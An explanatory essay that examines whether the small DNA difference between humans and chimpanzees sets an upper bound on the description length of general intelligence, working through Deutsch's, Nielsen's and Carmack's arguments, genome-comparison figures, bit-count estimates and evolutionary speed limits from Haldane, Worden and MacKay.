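# Does the human–chimpanzee genetic difference limit how hard general intelligence is to build?

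## What is the argument, and who has made it?

According to the difference argument, the small DNA difference between humans and chimpanzees shows that general intelligence requires only a short set of instructions. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, made this argument in a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, and the Oxford Martin School (2012) carries a shorter version. He reasoned that because humans have general intelligence and apes do not, the instructions for it must lie somewhere in the few places where human DNA differs from chimpanzee DNA. He thought it plausible that engineers needed just one more idea to build a machine with general intelligence, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever".

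General intelligence here means the ability to learn and solve problems across nearly all the fields in which people can. An artificial system with this ability would be an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Others, including the physicist Michael Nielsen and the programmer John Carmack, have reached similarly optimistic conclusions to Deutsch's, but by different reasoning. Some of them never mention chimpanzees and rely instead on the related whole-genome argument, that the instructions for building a human brain can be no longer than the human genome, about 750 megabytes.

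### DNA, bits and description length

Nearly every cell of the body carries DNA, a long molecule that parents pass on to their offspring. Pairs of chemical units called bases hold its two strands together. Each of the four bases, A, C, G and T, has a fixed partner on the other strand, so one letter is enough to describe a base pair. The human genome, one full set of human DNA, has roughly 3 billion base pairs.

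A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Two such questions pick out one letter from four, so a base pair holds at most two bits. Three billion base pairs then hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 million bytes of eight bits each. (Some people give 700 or 715 megabytes. That is the same multiplication with 1,048,576 bytes to the megabyte.)

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell copies into RNA, usually to make a protein. The parts that code for proteins make up only one or two per cent of the human genome. The rest includes regulatory DNA, which doesn't code for proteins but controls when, where and how strongly cells use their genes. Biologists call this use gene expression. For example, a change in regulatory DNA can keep a gene active for longer in the growing brain without changing the gene's protein.

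The word "recipe" also has a precise counterpart, description length, which mathematicians know as Kolmogorov complexity. The description length of a thing is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it:

$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

Here $x$ is the thing, $U$ is some fixed programming language, $p$ is a program in that language and $|p|$ is its length in bits. For example, the Python program `print("01" * 500000)` has 20 characters, or 160 bits, and prints a million digits. A record of a million coin tosses is as long as that output, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the record will print it.

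No general method exists for finding the shortest program, so a program that works gives only an upper limit on the description length. A genome also gives only an upper limit, because a shorter recipe may exist. The definition also leaves out the effort it takes to find $p$ and the time $p$ takes to run, both of which would matter to an engineer.

General intelligence is harder to define. The entry *general intelligence* on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, explains it with the same comparison that Deutsch uses. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, but people seem far better at learning a huge variety of subjects. On this account, "general" describes the range of subjects a mind can learn, not how well it does in each, so a general machine could in principle be worse or better than people.

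### The argument in five steps

Deutsch packs most of the reasoning into one sentence. Spread out, it runs:

1. Humans have general intelligence and chimpanzees do not.
2. Humans inherit the cause of this difference in their DNA.
3. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ only a little.
4. So the recipe that must be added to an ape's to give general intelligence is short.
5. A short recipe is within engineers' reach.

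Step 5 depends on a computer being able to follow the recipe. Deutsch argues that it could, because computation is universal. He holds that the laws of physics allow a program on a general-purpose computer to simulate any physical object in as much detail as one likes, given enough time and memory. A brain is a physical object, so some program can do what a brain does.

Each of the five steps has its critics. Step 1 can fail because chimpanzees already have part of the ability. Discover's *The 2% Difference* reports that they can learn logical operations with symbols and have a relative sense of number, though this comes nowhere near what people do. If chimpanzees have part of the ability, much of the genetic information behind it is in DNA that both species share, and the size of the difference between them leaves that information out. Step 1 can also fail if people are less general than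 they suppose. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) rejects the common assumption that human-level AI and AGI are the same thing. This does little to weaken Deutsch's argument, because his AGI only has to do what people do.

Step 2 attributes the human advantage to genetic inheritance, but culture is the obvious alternative explanation. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, traces the advantage to symbolic language and cumulative culture, the build-up of knowledge over generations. If he is right, much of what separates an engineer from a chimpanzee is knowledge kept in libraries and workshops rather than in DNA. Chimpanzees raised in human homes still do not learn algebra, so genes must contribute something.

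The objection to step 3 is that the size of the genetic difference depends on what is counted. Most people have 1 per cent in mind, but the Catalan newspaper Ara puts the difference above 10 per cent when insertions, deletions and duplications are included. This hurts the argument less than it seems to, because 10 per cent of the human genome is only about 75 megabytes.

Most of the argument's problems are in step 4. One objection concerns gene regulation. Scientific American's *Gene Activity, Not Sequence, Makes Us Human* reports that Svante Pääbo of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology and his colleagues compared three million letters of chimpanzee DNA with the draft human genome and found a difference of 1.3 per cent. They concluded that something other than the makeup of the genes must set humans apart, and pointed to how active the genes are. A few changed letters in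 regulatory DNA can alter the activity of many genes, so a small difference in DNA need not mean a small difference in brains. Deutsch could accept this, because the changed letters are still few. The related point that DNA does nothing by itself is a stronger objection to his argument. The letters only produce a brain through a living cell and a long development, and if those supply information of their own, counting letters underestimates the information needed to build a brain.

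Another objection to step 4 is that humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor. In 2008, a lecturer at the University of Texas at Austin told students it was a myth that the similarity of the two genomes shows that human intelligence lies in a tiny part of the genome. The lecturer took the similarity as evidence only of common descent, but believed on other grounds that the basis of human-like intelligence does occupy a very small part of the genome. A car that runs may differ from one that doesn't only in having spark plugs, but nobody could learn to build a car by studying the plugs. Similarly, the DNA that only humans have may be a small part that works because of everything around it.

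Step 5 can fail even if the first four hold. A LessWrong reader discussing Deutsch's essay, originally titled *Creative blocks*, argued that finding new solutions always takes some form of search and that no shortcut exists. The reader cited the no-free-lunch theorem, the result that no search method beats the others when averaged over all possible problems. The reader's claim is too strong, because nobody has to solve all possible problems, and real ones have structure that a good method can use. But the reader is right that something short can still be hard to find.

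### What "hard to build" can mean

Step 5 relies on an ambiguity, because people call a thing hard to build for at least three reasons, and the length of its recipe is only one of them.

Some things do require long instructions. A program that calculates income tax correctly has to contain the many pages of rules in the tax law, and no clever idea can replace them. If general intelligence were like this, the obstacle to building it would be writing down a very large number of separate facts and rules, which would take a very large team.

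In other cases the recipe is short but hard to find. The combination of a six-digit padlock takes about 20 bits to write down, but someone who does not know it may need a million tries. Scientific ideas are often like this too. A one-line equation can take generations to find, and we can infer little from its length about how long the next one will take.

Or the recipe may be short and known but need more computing power than we can get. A program that plays perfect chess needs only the rules and an instruction to examine every possible continuation to the end of the game. Any competent student can write it, but there are too many continuations for any computer ever to finish running it.

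If the difference argument works, it limits only the recipe. Deutsch's appeal to physics does not limit the machine, because it assumes "enough time and memory". A small DNA difference does not limit the search either, because evolution searched for a very long time and across a great many animals.

### Deutsch and the difference in kind

Deutsch relies on step 1 more heavily than anyone else. In his view, people create new explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and apes do not do this at all. He cites Richard Byrne's research on gorillas, which he takes to show that apes learn useful behaviours from one another without ever understanding what the behaviours are for. He is equally unimpressed by apes that pass the mirror test, in which an animal uses a mirror to learn about itself. He says software developers could easily write a program that passes it, and that presumably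 nobody has because the ability is trivial and fairly useless.

This is how Deutsch gets past the spark-plug problem. If everything an ape does is something programmers already know how to produce, then the DNA that humans share with chimpanzees contains nothing engineers still need to work out, and only the difference is left to explain. That was a very generous view of programming in 2012. No machine of the time could forage in a forest or look after an infant, and recognising oneself in a mirror is a poor substitute for either. Deutsch gives one example of an ape ability that is easy to program, but no argument that the shared part is easy in general.

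He also gives no figure in bits and names no genes. The comparison with chimpanzees comes at the very end of the Oxford Martin School version. He presents it as "yet another consequence" of a claim he has argued for at length, that general intelligence differs in kind from what other programs do. Readers who doubt that claim have no separate reason to accept what he draws from it.

Deutsch thinks the idea had not turned up because researchers had the wrong theory of knowledge, and that the field had made no progress in six decades as a result. They thought of a mind as a device that turns experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas. He thinks they need the philosophy of Karl Popper, who held that all learning is trial and the elimination of error. He wrote that the whole problem is philosophical, and that once researchers see it in the right terms the answer "cannot be all that difficult".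 So he agrees with the people who expect AGI soon that little may be missing, but he has a low opinion of nearly everything they were doing to find it.

### Nielsen and the hundred Nobel prizes

Michael Nielsen, who has written textbooks on quantum computing and on neural networks, makes the argument more cautiously and more explicitly in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, the appendix to his online book *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. He compares two ways to measure how complicated a brain is. The first is to count its neurons (nerve cells) and the connections between them, which number about 100 billion and 100 trillion respectively. If understanding intelligence meant understanding each connection, a simple account would be impossible.

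The other way is to ask how much genetic information it takes to specify the brain's design. Nielsen assumes for the sake of argument that half of the DNA difference between humans and chimpanzees concerns the brain, and gets about 125 million bits, which as text would be some thirty times as long as the King James Bible. That is roughly half a billion times fewer bits than a crude description of all the brain's connections would take. The genome therefore cannot list the connections and can only lay down a broad architecture and some basic principles, from which a child with decent food and a stimulating environment grows up intelligent.

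Nielsen says that thirty Bibles may be too much for one person to understand, but that a group of specialists could perhaps manage it together. He does not believe that anyone will ever find a program of up to a thousand lines that implements artificial intelligence, and he expects that it needs many simple and powerful ideas, rather than Deutsch's single idea. He ends with the mathematician Jack Schwartz, who listened to a shouting match between AI's believers and sceptics and, when asked, said that some of these developments might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away".

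Unlike Deutsch, Nielsen states the main weakness of the comparison. Chimpanzees are remarkable thinkers, and the key to intelligence may lie mostly in what they share with humans, in which case the human brain would be a minor upgrade to the chimpanzee brain. He guesses that the most interesting principles are in what differs between them, but he calls this "conventional human chauvinism" and admits he has no compelling argument for it.

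Nielsen's main experimental evidence seems to point to the DNA that humans and chimpanzees share. In 2000 a team led by Mriganka Sur reported that it had rewired the brains of newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the auditory cortex, which normally handles hearing. The auditory cortex began to develop an orientation map, an arrangement of cells that respond to particular directions, normally found in the visual cortex. The map was more disorderly than usual. In simple tests the animals could also learn to respond differently to lights from different directions. Nielsen takes this as limited support for the idea that different parts of the brain learn by common principles, which seems fair. But a learning principle found in ferrets is probably very old, in which case chimpanzees have it too. The experiment gives some reason to expect a short recipe for how cortex learns, but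 no reason to look for it in the DNA that separates humans from chimpanzees.

Nielsen also considers the opposing view. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, held that intelligence comes from a vast diversity of simple processes rather than a single trick. He pointed to the hundreds of brain regions with different structures and functions. Nielsen replies that these regions might all arise from common principles, though he does not claim to know that they do, much as one law of gravitation accounts for both comets and planets.

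### Estimates in megabytes

Other versions convert the DNA difference directly into an amount of software. Byron Reese did so in an episode of AI Minute, a short podcast from the technology site Gigaom. He starts from 700 megabytes of "code" in human DNA and says that as little as half a per cent of it differs from a chimpanzee's. That comes to a few megabytes, which he suggests might be all one needs to build something that can go on to become intelligent. Reese presents this as an interesting line of thought and does not say that he believes it. His half a per cent is lower than most published figures. A bigger problem is that he treats a megabyte of DNA as equivalent to a megabyte of source code, as if a cell and a computer did the same amount with each byte.

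*Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning* (2015) gives a far smaller figure, 11 kilobytes, which it credits to a 2008 work by Berglas. This is less than the size of many web pages. It is the product of four numbers: the genome's 715 megabytes, the roughly 1.5 per cent of it that codes for proteins, the tenth of that assumed to be related to intelligence, and the 1 per cent of that tenth that differs between the species. The 2015 paper allows that Berglas may be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude, "but hardly more", and concludes that the algorithm for general intelligence must be simple compared with modern software.

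That margin is too narrow, because Nielsen's figure for the same two genomes is 125 million bits, or about 16 megabytes, which is some 1,400 times as much as 11 kilobytes. Berglas leaves out regulatory DNA altogether, which looks like a mistake given Pääbo's remarks about gene activity. Nielsen counts every difference and then attributes half of them to the brain, though he says that no one knows the true fraction.

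An article published by INFORMS (2023), an operations research society, bases the argument on the whole human genome instead of the difference from chimpanzees. It suggests that the neocortex, the part of the brain that people think with, may take up 1 per cent of human DNA, or perhaps 10. At the lower figure, a complete AGI might fit into 7.5 megabytes, which the article says a research team could write in a few years. But it also concedes that nobody knows what to write. The estimate therefore covers only the time needed to type the program once someone has thought of it, which clearly shows the gap between steps 4 and 5.

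### Carmack's tens of thousands of lines

John Carmack was the lead programmer of the video games Doom and Quake and later worked on AGI at his own company, Keen Technologies. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022, he said that AGI would probably take tens of thousands of lines of code, which one person could conceivably write. He bet that fewer than six key insights were missing and that each would fit on the back of an envelope. The reason he gave there was that large recent advances in machine learning had come from fairly simple ideas.

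Carmack also connects the estimate to DNA, but he uses the whole human genome rather than a comparison with the chimpanzee. In Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack's 'Different Path' to Artificial General Intelligence*, he argues that a person's entire DNA is less than a gigabyte, that the brain's share is a "tiny slice" of about 40 megabytes, and that even this is not tightly coded. He infers that it doesn't take all that much code to make people intelligent.

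The DNA figure alone does not produce Carmack's estimate. At 40 characters a line, 40 megabytes is about a million lines of code, and his estimate is perhaps a thirtieth of that. The rest has to come from his experience as a programmer. In the same interview, he says that the source code of GPT-3, a language model, and of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, runs to thousands of lines, on top of large frameworks that other people wrote. Those lines do not include the learned parameters, the numbers in a neural network that are set during training. GPT-3 has well over a hundred billion of them.

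Another problem with counting lines is that a program's length depends on what the system it runs on can already do. Clark (2022) passed Carmack's claim on to a mailing list in *The code for AGI will be simple*. Telmo Menezes replied that a few lines of modern Python rely on decades of other programmers' work, and asked how many lines there were in the Linux kernel. The operating system has the same role here as the ape has in the spark-plug problem.

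Carmack says that a short program could still be expensive to run. He told Fridman that the code would fit on a thumb drive, but anyone who stole it would still have to build the right data centre and give the system a curriculum of life experience before it was worth anything. He expected a human-level system to need thousands of graphics processors at first and to cost perhaps $1,000 an hour. He was still looking for such a program when he gave a talk about a robot that plays a real Atari console with a camera and a mechanical joystick (Amii, *Keen Technologies Research Directions*, 2025).

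Carmack and Deutsch both think that only a few ideas are missing, but they would look for them in different places. Carmack believes that animal intelligence is closer to human intelligence than people like to think, and that the gap looks wider than it is because of culture and the ways humans can take in and express information. In the Dallas interview he complained that nobody could yet build something that acts like a mouse or a cat. If engineers lack the ideas needed to build even that, the missing ideas are in DNA that humans share with mice, and the small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees is irrelevant to how many there are.

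## How many bits separate the two genomes?

Every version of the difference argument depends on a figure for the DNA difference, and published figures range from about 1 per cent to almost 15 per cent. Their defenders disagree about what counts as one difference, but mostly agree about the DNA itself.

To compare two genomes, a program aligns their sequences so that as many letters as possible match, leaving a gap wherever one genome has letters that the other lacks. *Human and Chimpanzee* (2025), an article on The Panda's Thumb, a blog that defends evolutionary biology against creationists, shows how much the result depends on what is counted. In its example, two sequences about 60 letters long differ at one letter, and one of them also has nine extra letters in a row. The changed letter is a substitution. The nine extra letters are an indel, a stretch that one lineage gained or the other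 lost, probably through a single mutation. Counting mutations gives two differences in 60, or 3.3 per cent, while counting letters gives ten, or 16.7 per cent.

### One per cent and four per cent

The familiar figure of 1 per cent counts substitutions and ignores insertions and deletions. Its standard source is *Initial sequence of the chimpanzee genome and comparison with the human genome* (2005), in which the Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium published a draft genome of one chimpanzee. The consortium aligned about 2.4 billion letters with the human genome and found that 1.23 per cent differed, or about 35 million substitutions across the genome. It estimated that 14 to 22 per cent of these substitutions are at positions that still vary among humans or among chimpanzees, and so do not separate the species. Excluding them lowers the rate to 1.06 per cent or less.

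The same comparison found about 5 million indels. They are rarer than substitutions, but some are very long, and Mekel-Bobrov and Lahn (2006), in *What makes us human*, put their total length at roughly 90 million letters. Adding those to the 35 million substitutions gives 125 million letters out of 3 billion, which is why *Comparing the human and chimpanzee genomes* gives the difference as "not approximately 1%, but approximately 4%". Counting each indel as one event instead gives 40 million differences, or 1.3 per cent. The Panda's Thumb argues for counting events because that measures evolutionary distance. That is a good reason for a biologist, but neither count measures the number of bits separating the two genomes.

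In *MUMmer4*, Marçais, Delcher and colleagues (2018) tested their software for comparing long sequences on newer versions of both genomes, and found a difference of 1.93 per cent over 2.78 billion letters. They suggest this is higher than 1.23 per cent because their alignment took in 16 per cent more DNA and may have counted more of the small indels. The 1.93 per cent excludes the 9.9 per cent of the human sequence and 4.2 per cent of the chimpanzee sequence that did not align at all.

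### What fails to align

Older chimpanzee genomes had thousands of gaps, and researchers had used the human genome as a template to assemble them. Suntsova and Buzdin (2020), in *Differences between human and chimpanzee genomes and their implications in gene expression*, point out that this "humanized" the ape genomes and hid some of the differences. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, avoided this by sequencing six ape species almost from end to end. They report that 12.5 to 27.3 per cent of an ape genome either failed to align or had no simple one-to-one match.

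The top of that range comes from comparing humans with gorillas. For humans and chimpanzees, The Panda's Thumb cites 13.3 per cent for gaps from the supplement, and up to 14.9 per cent for gaps and substitutions together. Salvo's *The “1 Percent” Deception*, which disputes the low figure, gives 12.5 to 13.3 per cent for gaps. This range probably arises because the result depends on which of the two genomes the percentage is calculated from.

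The supplement to *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* also has tables for this pair, from three different alignments. Leaving aside the sex chromosomes, 11.0, 13.9 and 15.0 per cent of the human DNA had no one-to-one partner in the chimpanzee. Where partners exist, about 1.3 per cent of the letters differ, so the substitution rate from 2005 has held up well. (The supplement's running text gives 0.15 to 0.16 per cent. That must be a slip, because it gives 0.16 per cent for two humans.)

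Chimpanzees have a counterpart to much of this DNA. In the alignment that gave 13.9 per cent, only 8.5 per cent of the human DNA had no match, and the other 5.4 per cent had a match but not a unique one. If humans have three copies of a stretch and chimpanzees have two, the program cannot pair them one to one, even if the third copy contains nothing new. Yoo and colleagues attribute the gaps partly to DNA that has changed fast and partly to the technical limits of aligning repetitive regions.

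Comparing two human genomes provides a useful check. Two of the three tables include a second complete human genome. In one, 6.8 per cent of the first human genome had no one-to-one counterpart in the second, against 11.0 per cent for the chimpanzee. In the other, the figures were 11.0 and 15.0 per cent. Most of the headline figure therefore also appears between two humans. Subtracting the human figure from the chimpanzee one leaves about four percentage points in both cases, which happens to be close to the older estimate. This subtraction is crude, because DNA that varies among people may differ even more from a chimpanzee's, but it shows that 15 per cent is a poor measure of what sets humans apart.

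Gorillas differ from one another by 13.8 per cent on the same measure, more than the 13.3 per cent between humans and chimpanzees, though according to the supplement this may be partly because the gorilla sequence is more fragmented. The Panda's Thumb reports that Casey Luskin of the Discovery Institute, who promoted the 14.9 per cent figure, first published the supplement's chart with the within-species comparisons cut off. He later put them back and said he had only meant to simplify.

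Yoo and colleagues' catalogue of the regions whose structure differs most shows what kinds of DNA fail to align. These regions total on average 327 million letters in each ape lineage, or about 10 per cent of the genome. They include centromeres (the parts by which a dividing cell pulls its chromosomes apart), the short arms of certain chromosomes, and caps of repetitive DNA near chromosome ends, which chimpanzees have and humans lack. According to Kuderna's *Evolutionary insights from complete ape genomes*, those short arms in humans carry almost no genes apart from many copies of the ones for ribosomal RNA. But the unaligned DNA can't all be dismissed as junk, because the catalogue also includes duplicated stretches that are rich in genes, and duplication has given humans a few genes of their own that researchers connect with the evolution of the frontal cortex.

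Still, the size of an unaligned region can matter little, as the Y chromosome shows. It is about 62 million letters long, and no alignment in the supplement matches more than 17 per cent of it one-to-one with the chimpanzee genome. That leaves over 50 million unmatched letters, more than all the substitutions in the genome, yet women have general intelligence without any of them.

### From letters to bits

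Nielsen's estimate in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* uses the 4 per cent figure. He starts with 125 million differing base pairs, which matches the 35 million substitutions plus 90 million letters of indels. At two bits each, that makes 250 million bits, or about 31 megabytes, and he then assigns half of it to the brain. He notes that genomes are redundant, so two bits per letter may be too many, and says that at worst he is overestimating.

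He could also be underestimating, because two bits identify a letter but not its place. Suppose someone has a complete chimpanzee genome and wants to turn it into a human one. A list of 35 million letters is useless to them unless they know where each letter goes. What they need is a program that takes the chimpanzee genome as input and prints the human genome. The length of the shortest such program is the conditional description length, the number of bits needed to produce one thing when another is already in hand:

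$$K(x \mid y) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p, y) = x\,\}$$

Here $x$ is the human genome, $y$ is the chimpanzee genome, and $U$ and $p$ are the programming language and the program, as before.

Writing out every position in full would be wasteful. It takes about 31.5 bits to name one position among 3 billion, but substitutions come along every 81 letters on average, so it is cheaper to go through the genome in order and record the distance to the next one. Information theory gives the lowest average cost of such a record. If a fraction $p$ of the letters have changed ($p$ is now a rate, no longer a program), and the changes fall at random, then marking them costs

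$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits for each letter of the genome. Each marked position also needs its new letter. The old letter is no longer possible, which leaves three, so this costs $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits, instead of two. The full cost per letter of genome is therefore $H(p) + p\log_2 3$.

With $p = 0.0123$, the first term is 0.096 and the second is 0.019, for a total of about 0.115 bits per letter. Over 3 billion letters, that is about 345 million bits, or 43 megabytes. Each substitution takes a little over nine bits to encode, and nearly eight of them specify its location. Encoding the substitutions alone therefore takes more bits than Nielsen allowed for the entire difference, even though they make up little more than a quarter of his 125 million letters.

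Nielsen's shortcut of counting two bits per letter happens to work for the indels. Deleting DNA that only chimpanzees have takes a position and a length but no letters, so only the DNA unique to humans has to be spelled out. The consortium found that about 1.5 per cent of each species' sequence is unique to it, so the human share is half of the 90 million letters. Those 45 million letters take 90 million bits. Recording the position, length and type (insertion or deletion) of 5 million indels takes roughly another 85 million bits. The total is about 175 million bits, close to the 180 million that Nielsen's shortcut gives. Substitutions and indels together come to about 65 megabytes, roughly twice his figure for the whole difference.

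### Narrower counts

The 43 megabytes include changes in both the human and chimpanzee lineages. Suntsova and Buzdin describe the whole 1.23 per cent as human-specific, but about half of it arose in the chimpanzee lineage. Biologists tell the two halves apart by comparing both genomes with a third species. If a chimpanzee and a gorilla have the same letter at a position and a human has a different one, the human letter is probably the new one. Mekel-Bobrov and Lahn warn that the third species must be a fairly close relative, because a comparison with a species as distant as the mouse can be misleading at positions that change quickly.

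If we count only the half of the changes that arose on the human lineage, $p$ is about 0.00615 and the total drops to 24 megabytes. This is more than half of 43 megabytes because rarer changes lie further apart, so each one takes more bits to locate. The starting point is now the common ancestor's genome instead of a chimpanzee's. The 24-megabyte figure should be better for the difference argument, since mutations in the ancestors of chimpanzees after the split cannot have made humans intelligent.

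Function narrows the count further. According to Science News' *Chimps to People*, as many as 3 million of the differing base pairs lie in parts of the genome that code for proteins or do something else useful. The same formula covers all of these cases:

| Substitutions counted | Rate $p$ | Bits per letter of genome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0123 | 0.115 | 345 million bits (43 megabytes) |
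| Fixed between the species, at most | 0.0106 | 0.102 | 305 million bits (38 megabytes) |
| Human lineage only | 0.00615 | 0.064 | 191 million bits (24 megabytes) |
| In functional regions, at most | 0.001 | 0.013 | 39 million bits (5 megabytes) |

### Why a raw count overshoots

Changes don't fall at random, although the formula assumes they do. Where a C comes just before a G, cells often attach a chemical tag to the C, and the tagged C easily decays into a T. The consortium found that these sites make up 2.1 per cent of the aligned letters but account for a quarter of all substitutions. A program that took this into account would need fewer bits to record where the substitutions are, but this would reduce the total by only a few megabytes.

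Copied DNA compresses much better. Many indels are mobile elements, sequences that spread by inserting copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome. Suntsova and Buzdin list about 5,000 human-specific copies of one such element, Alu, and at least 2,000 of another, LINE-1. A full-length LINE-1 has about 6,000 letters, so writing it out at two bits per letter takes about 12,000 bits. But the chimpanzee genome already contains many nearly identical copies, so the program can copy one of those and paste it in. That takes two positions and a length, which fit in under 80 bits, plus corrections for the letters that have since mutated.

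Repeats within the unaligned DNA compress in the same way. At two bits per letter, 13.3 per cent of the genome would take up 100 megabytes. Yoo and colleagues describe a sequence of about 36 letters whose repeats fill 3.8 million letters of the gorilla genome but only 56,000 of the chimpanzee's. Counted letter by letter, that is a difference of millions. A program could store the 36 letters once, along with the number of repetitions, in under 100 bits, though real copies are imperfect and the corrections would add to that. Inversions, which are stretches of DNA that have been turned end to end, take even fewer bits. Mekel-Bobrov and Lahn cite estimates of more than 1,500 between the two species, the largest 62 million letters long. Each can be described by two positions, so the list fits into about 12 kilobytes.

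Most of the genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees probably do nothing, but even a better program would have to include them to reproduce the human genome exactly. The 2005 consortium attributed most of the differences to random genetic drift, the process by which changes spread through a population by chance. Many of these changes are neutral, meaning that they have no appreciable effect on survival or reproduction. A recipe for a human brain could leave out the neutral changes, and it wouldn't have to specify one particular person's genome. The supplement's tables show that two people differ at about one letter in a thousand, and either genome would produce a human brain.

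These totals are therefore upper bounds for someone who already has a chimpanzee genome. That many bits are enough to specify the listed changes, but the number that matters for intelligence could be far smaller. Nielsen acknowledges that most of his 125 million bits may be fine-tuning of minor details. Counting differing letters cannot rule out even a figure as low as Berglas's 11 kilobytes.

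## How much of the difference could natural selection have written?

Chance probably accounts for most of the 24 megabytes of change on the human lineage. If only natural selection can assemble something as useful as intelligence, the part of that change that produced intelligence can be no larger than what selection could add after the split from chimpanzees. Biologists and physicists have calculated such limits since the 1950s. Applied to human evolution, their methods give limits ranging from a few kilobytes to more than the genome can hold. The result depends mainly on how genes combine to affect fitness, the number of offspring an organism can expect to leave.

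### Counting bits and counting deaths

Suppose every couple in a stable population has four children, and on average two of them live to have children themselves. If genes alone decided which two, selection would pick half of the candidates in each generation, which is one yes-or-no choice, or one bit. With sixteen children per couple, only one in eight would reproduce, which makes three bits. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, puts the limit at about $\log_2(N/2)$ bits per generation, where $N$ is the number of offspring per couple. The paper is a postscript to Robert Worden's 1995 paper, in which he first derived the limit, and it quotes the physicist David MacKay, who traced the figure of one bit per generation back to Motoo Kimura in 1961.

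Real populations fall short of the limit because many deaths have nothing to do with genes. The remaining deaths also drive improvements in the immune system, the teeth and everything else, so only a share of the bit goes to the brain.

J. B. S. Haldane counted deaths instead of bits. Haldane (1957), in *The cost of natural selection*, worked out how many it takes to replace one version of a gene with a better one throughout a population. In the simplest case each organism has one copy of the gene. Let $x$ be the fraction that has the better version, and let the others die at an extra rate $s$. The extra deaths in each generation are then $s(1-x)$ of the population, while $x$ grows by $sx(1-x)$. Adding up the deaths from the starting fraction $x_0$ until the better version has taken over gives

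$$\int s(1-x)\,dt = \int_{x_0}^{1}\frac{dx}{x} = \ln\frac{1}{x_0}$$

The advantage $s$ cancels out, so a more useful gene spreads faster but the total number of deaths stays the same. If one organism in 10,000 has the better version at the start, the total is 9.2 times the population. Animals carry two copies of most genes, which doubles the total in the simplest case.

Haldane took 30 times the population size as the typical number of deaths needed for selection to replace one gene variant with another, in a summary quoted in *ReMine Strikes Back* (2008), a post on The Panda's Thumb. He also assumed that selection kills 10 per cent of each generation, according to an abstract by the biologist Leonard Nunney in another post there, *Nunney* (2008). At that rate, one replacement takes 300 generations (30 ÷ 0.1), which is Haldane's figure.

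Haldane's rate may be too slow. P. J. Darlington argued from six hypothetical cases that Haldane had overestimated the cost of selection, though he still thought it high enough to keep most species from ever being fully adapted. Frozen Evolution's *Haldane’s dilemma applies only to hard selection* challenges Haldane's assumption of hard selection, in which an organism dies because it falls below some fixed standard. If a forest can feed 100 animals and 200 are born, 100 will die whatever their genes are. Selection can then act on many genes at once by affecting which animals die, without adding deaths.

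### From generations to kilobytes

If the two lineages split between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago and a generation lasts 25 years, about 220,000 to 250,000 generations have passed. At one bit per generation, selection could have added at most 28 to 31 kilobytes, about 1/800 of the raw count.

Haldane's rate allows 730 to 830 replacements. The human lineage has accumulated about 17.5 million substitutions, so selection would have driven only one in some 22,000 of them. With changes this far apart, it takes about 25 bits to record the place and the new letter of each, and the full list would fit into 2.5 kilobytes. (This treats every replacement as a single changed letter. One replacement can also be a duplicated gene, but "copy this stretch to there" is a short instruction too.)

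The anti-evolution author ReMine used Haldane's figure to argue that humans and apes could not have diverged so far in the time available. TalkOrigins Archive's *Claim CB121* replies that most of the differences probably spread by drift, and that many others hitchhiked, spreading because they were linked to a favoured gene. The reply is right, and it also helps the difference argument, because selection did not have to produce most of the 17.5 million substitutions.

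Worden applies his limit to the brain. He measures information in bodies and behaviour instead of DNA. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and after selection all have blue, the species has gained one bit. It also gains one bit if the spread of body weights narrows from 10 kilograms either side of the average to 5. Animals with brains have lived through perhaps 100 million generations. Worden allows the brain a tenth of a bit per generation, so he estimates that the design of any animal's brain contains at most about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

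The human brain has expanded rapidly for only about 2 million years, and Worden concludes that its extra design, compared with other primates, is "at most only a few percent". A few per cent of 10 million bits is some tens of kilobytes. To reach that figure, he allows humans a few bits per generation, only some of which go to the brain. At the tenth of a bit he allows other animals, the 80,000 generations in 2 million years would give one kilobyte. (He counts 10,000 generations, which must be a slip, because each would be 200 years long.) Over the whole time since the split, the same rate gives about three kilobytes, at most a page of text.

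According to a critic's web page, *No Speed Limit For Evolution*, the 1995 paper went further and denied that humans have an inborn device for learning language, on the grounds that there had been no time for one to evolve. That conclusion follows from a limit of a few kilobytes only if such a device needs more than that, and nobody knows how much it needs.

### What recombination changes

MacKay disagreed with Worden by a factor of up to 10,000. In his 1999 model, as Worden describes it, a genome is a string of $G$ bits, each either good or bad, and an organism's fitness is the number of good bits. The population doubles in every generation, and then the less fit half dies. If $G = 10{,}000$ and the genomes start out random, the average organism has 5,000 good bits, with a standard deviation of 50. Removing the less fit half raises the average by about 40.

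If offspring were copies of one parent, the variation would soon run out, and new mutations would supply only about one bit per generation. Sexual reproduction restores the variation by recombining the parents' DNA, so the next generation can again gain about 40 bits. The gain per generation is on the order of $\sqrt{G}$.

Killing half of a population each generation can add more than one bit per generation, though not in the first. The first generation moves the good version at each place from 50 per cent of the population to 50.4, which adds only about half a bit of information over all 10,000 places. But the information grows with the square of the shift from 50 per cent. After ten generations the good versions are at 54 per cent and the total is about 46 bits, an average of about 4.6 bits a generation, and the rate is still rising.

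Worden puts the human genome at about 100 million bits. For a genome that size, MacKay's rate would be 10,000 bits a generation, which adds up to more than 2 billion bits since the split, over twenty times Worden's figure for the whole genome. MacKay's population would run out of bad bits to replace long before the present, so his rate sets no useful limit on the human difference.

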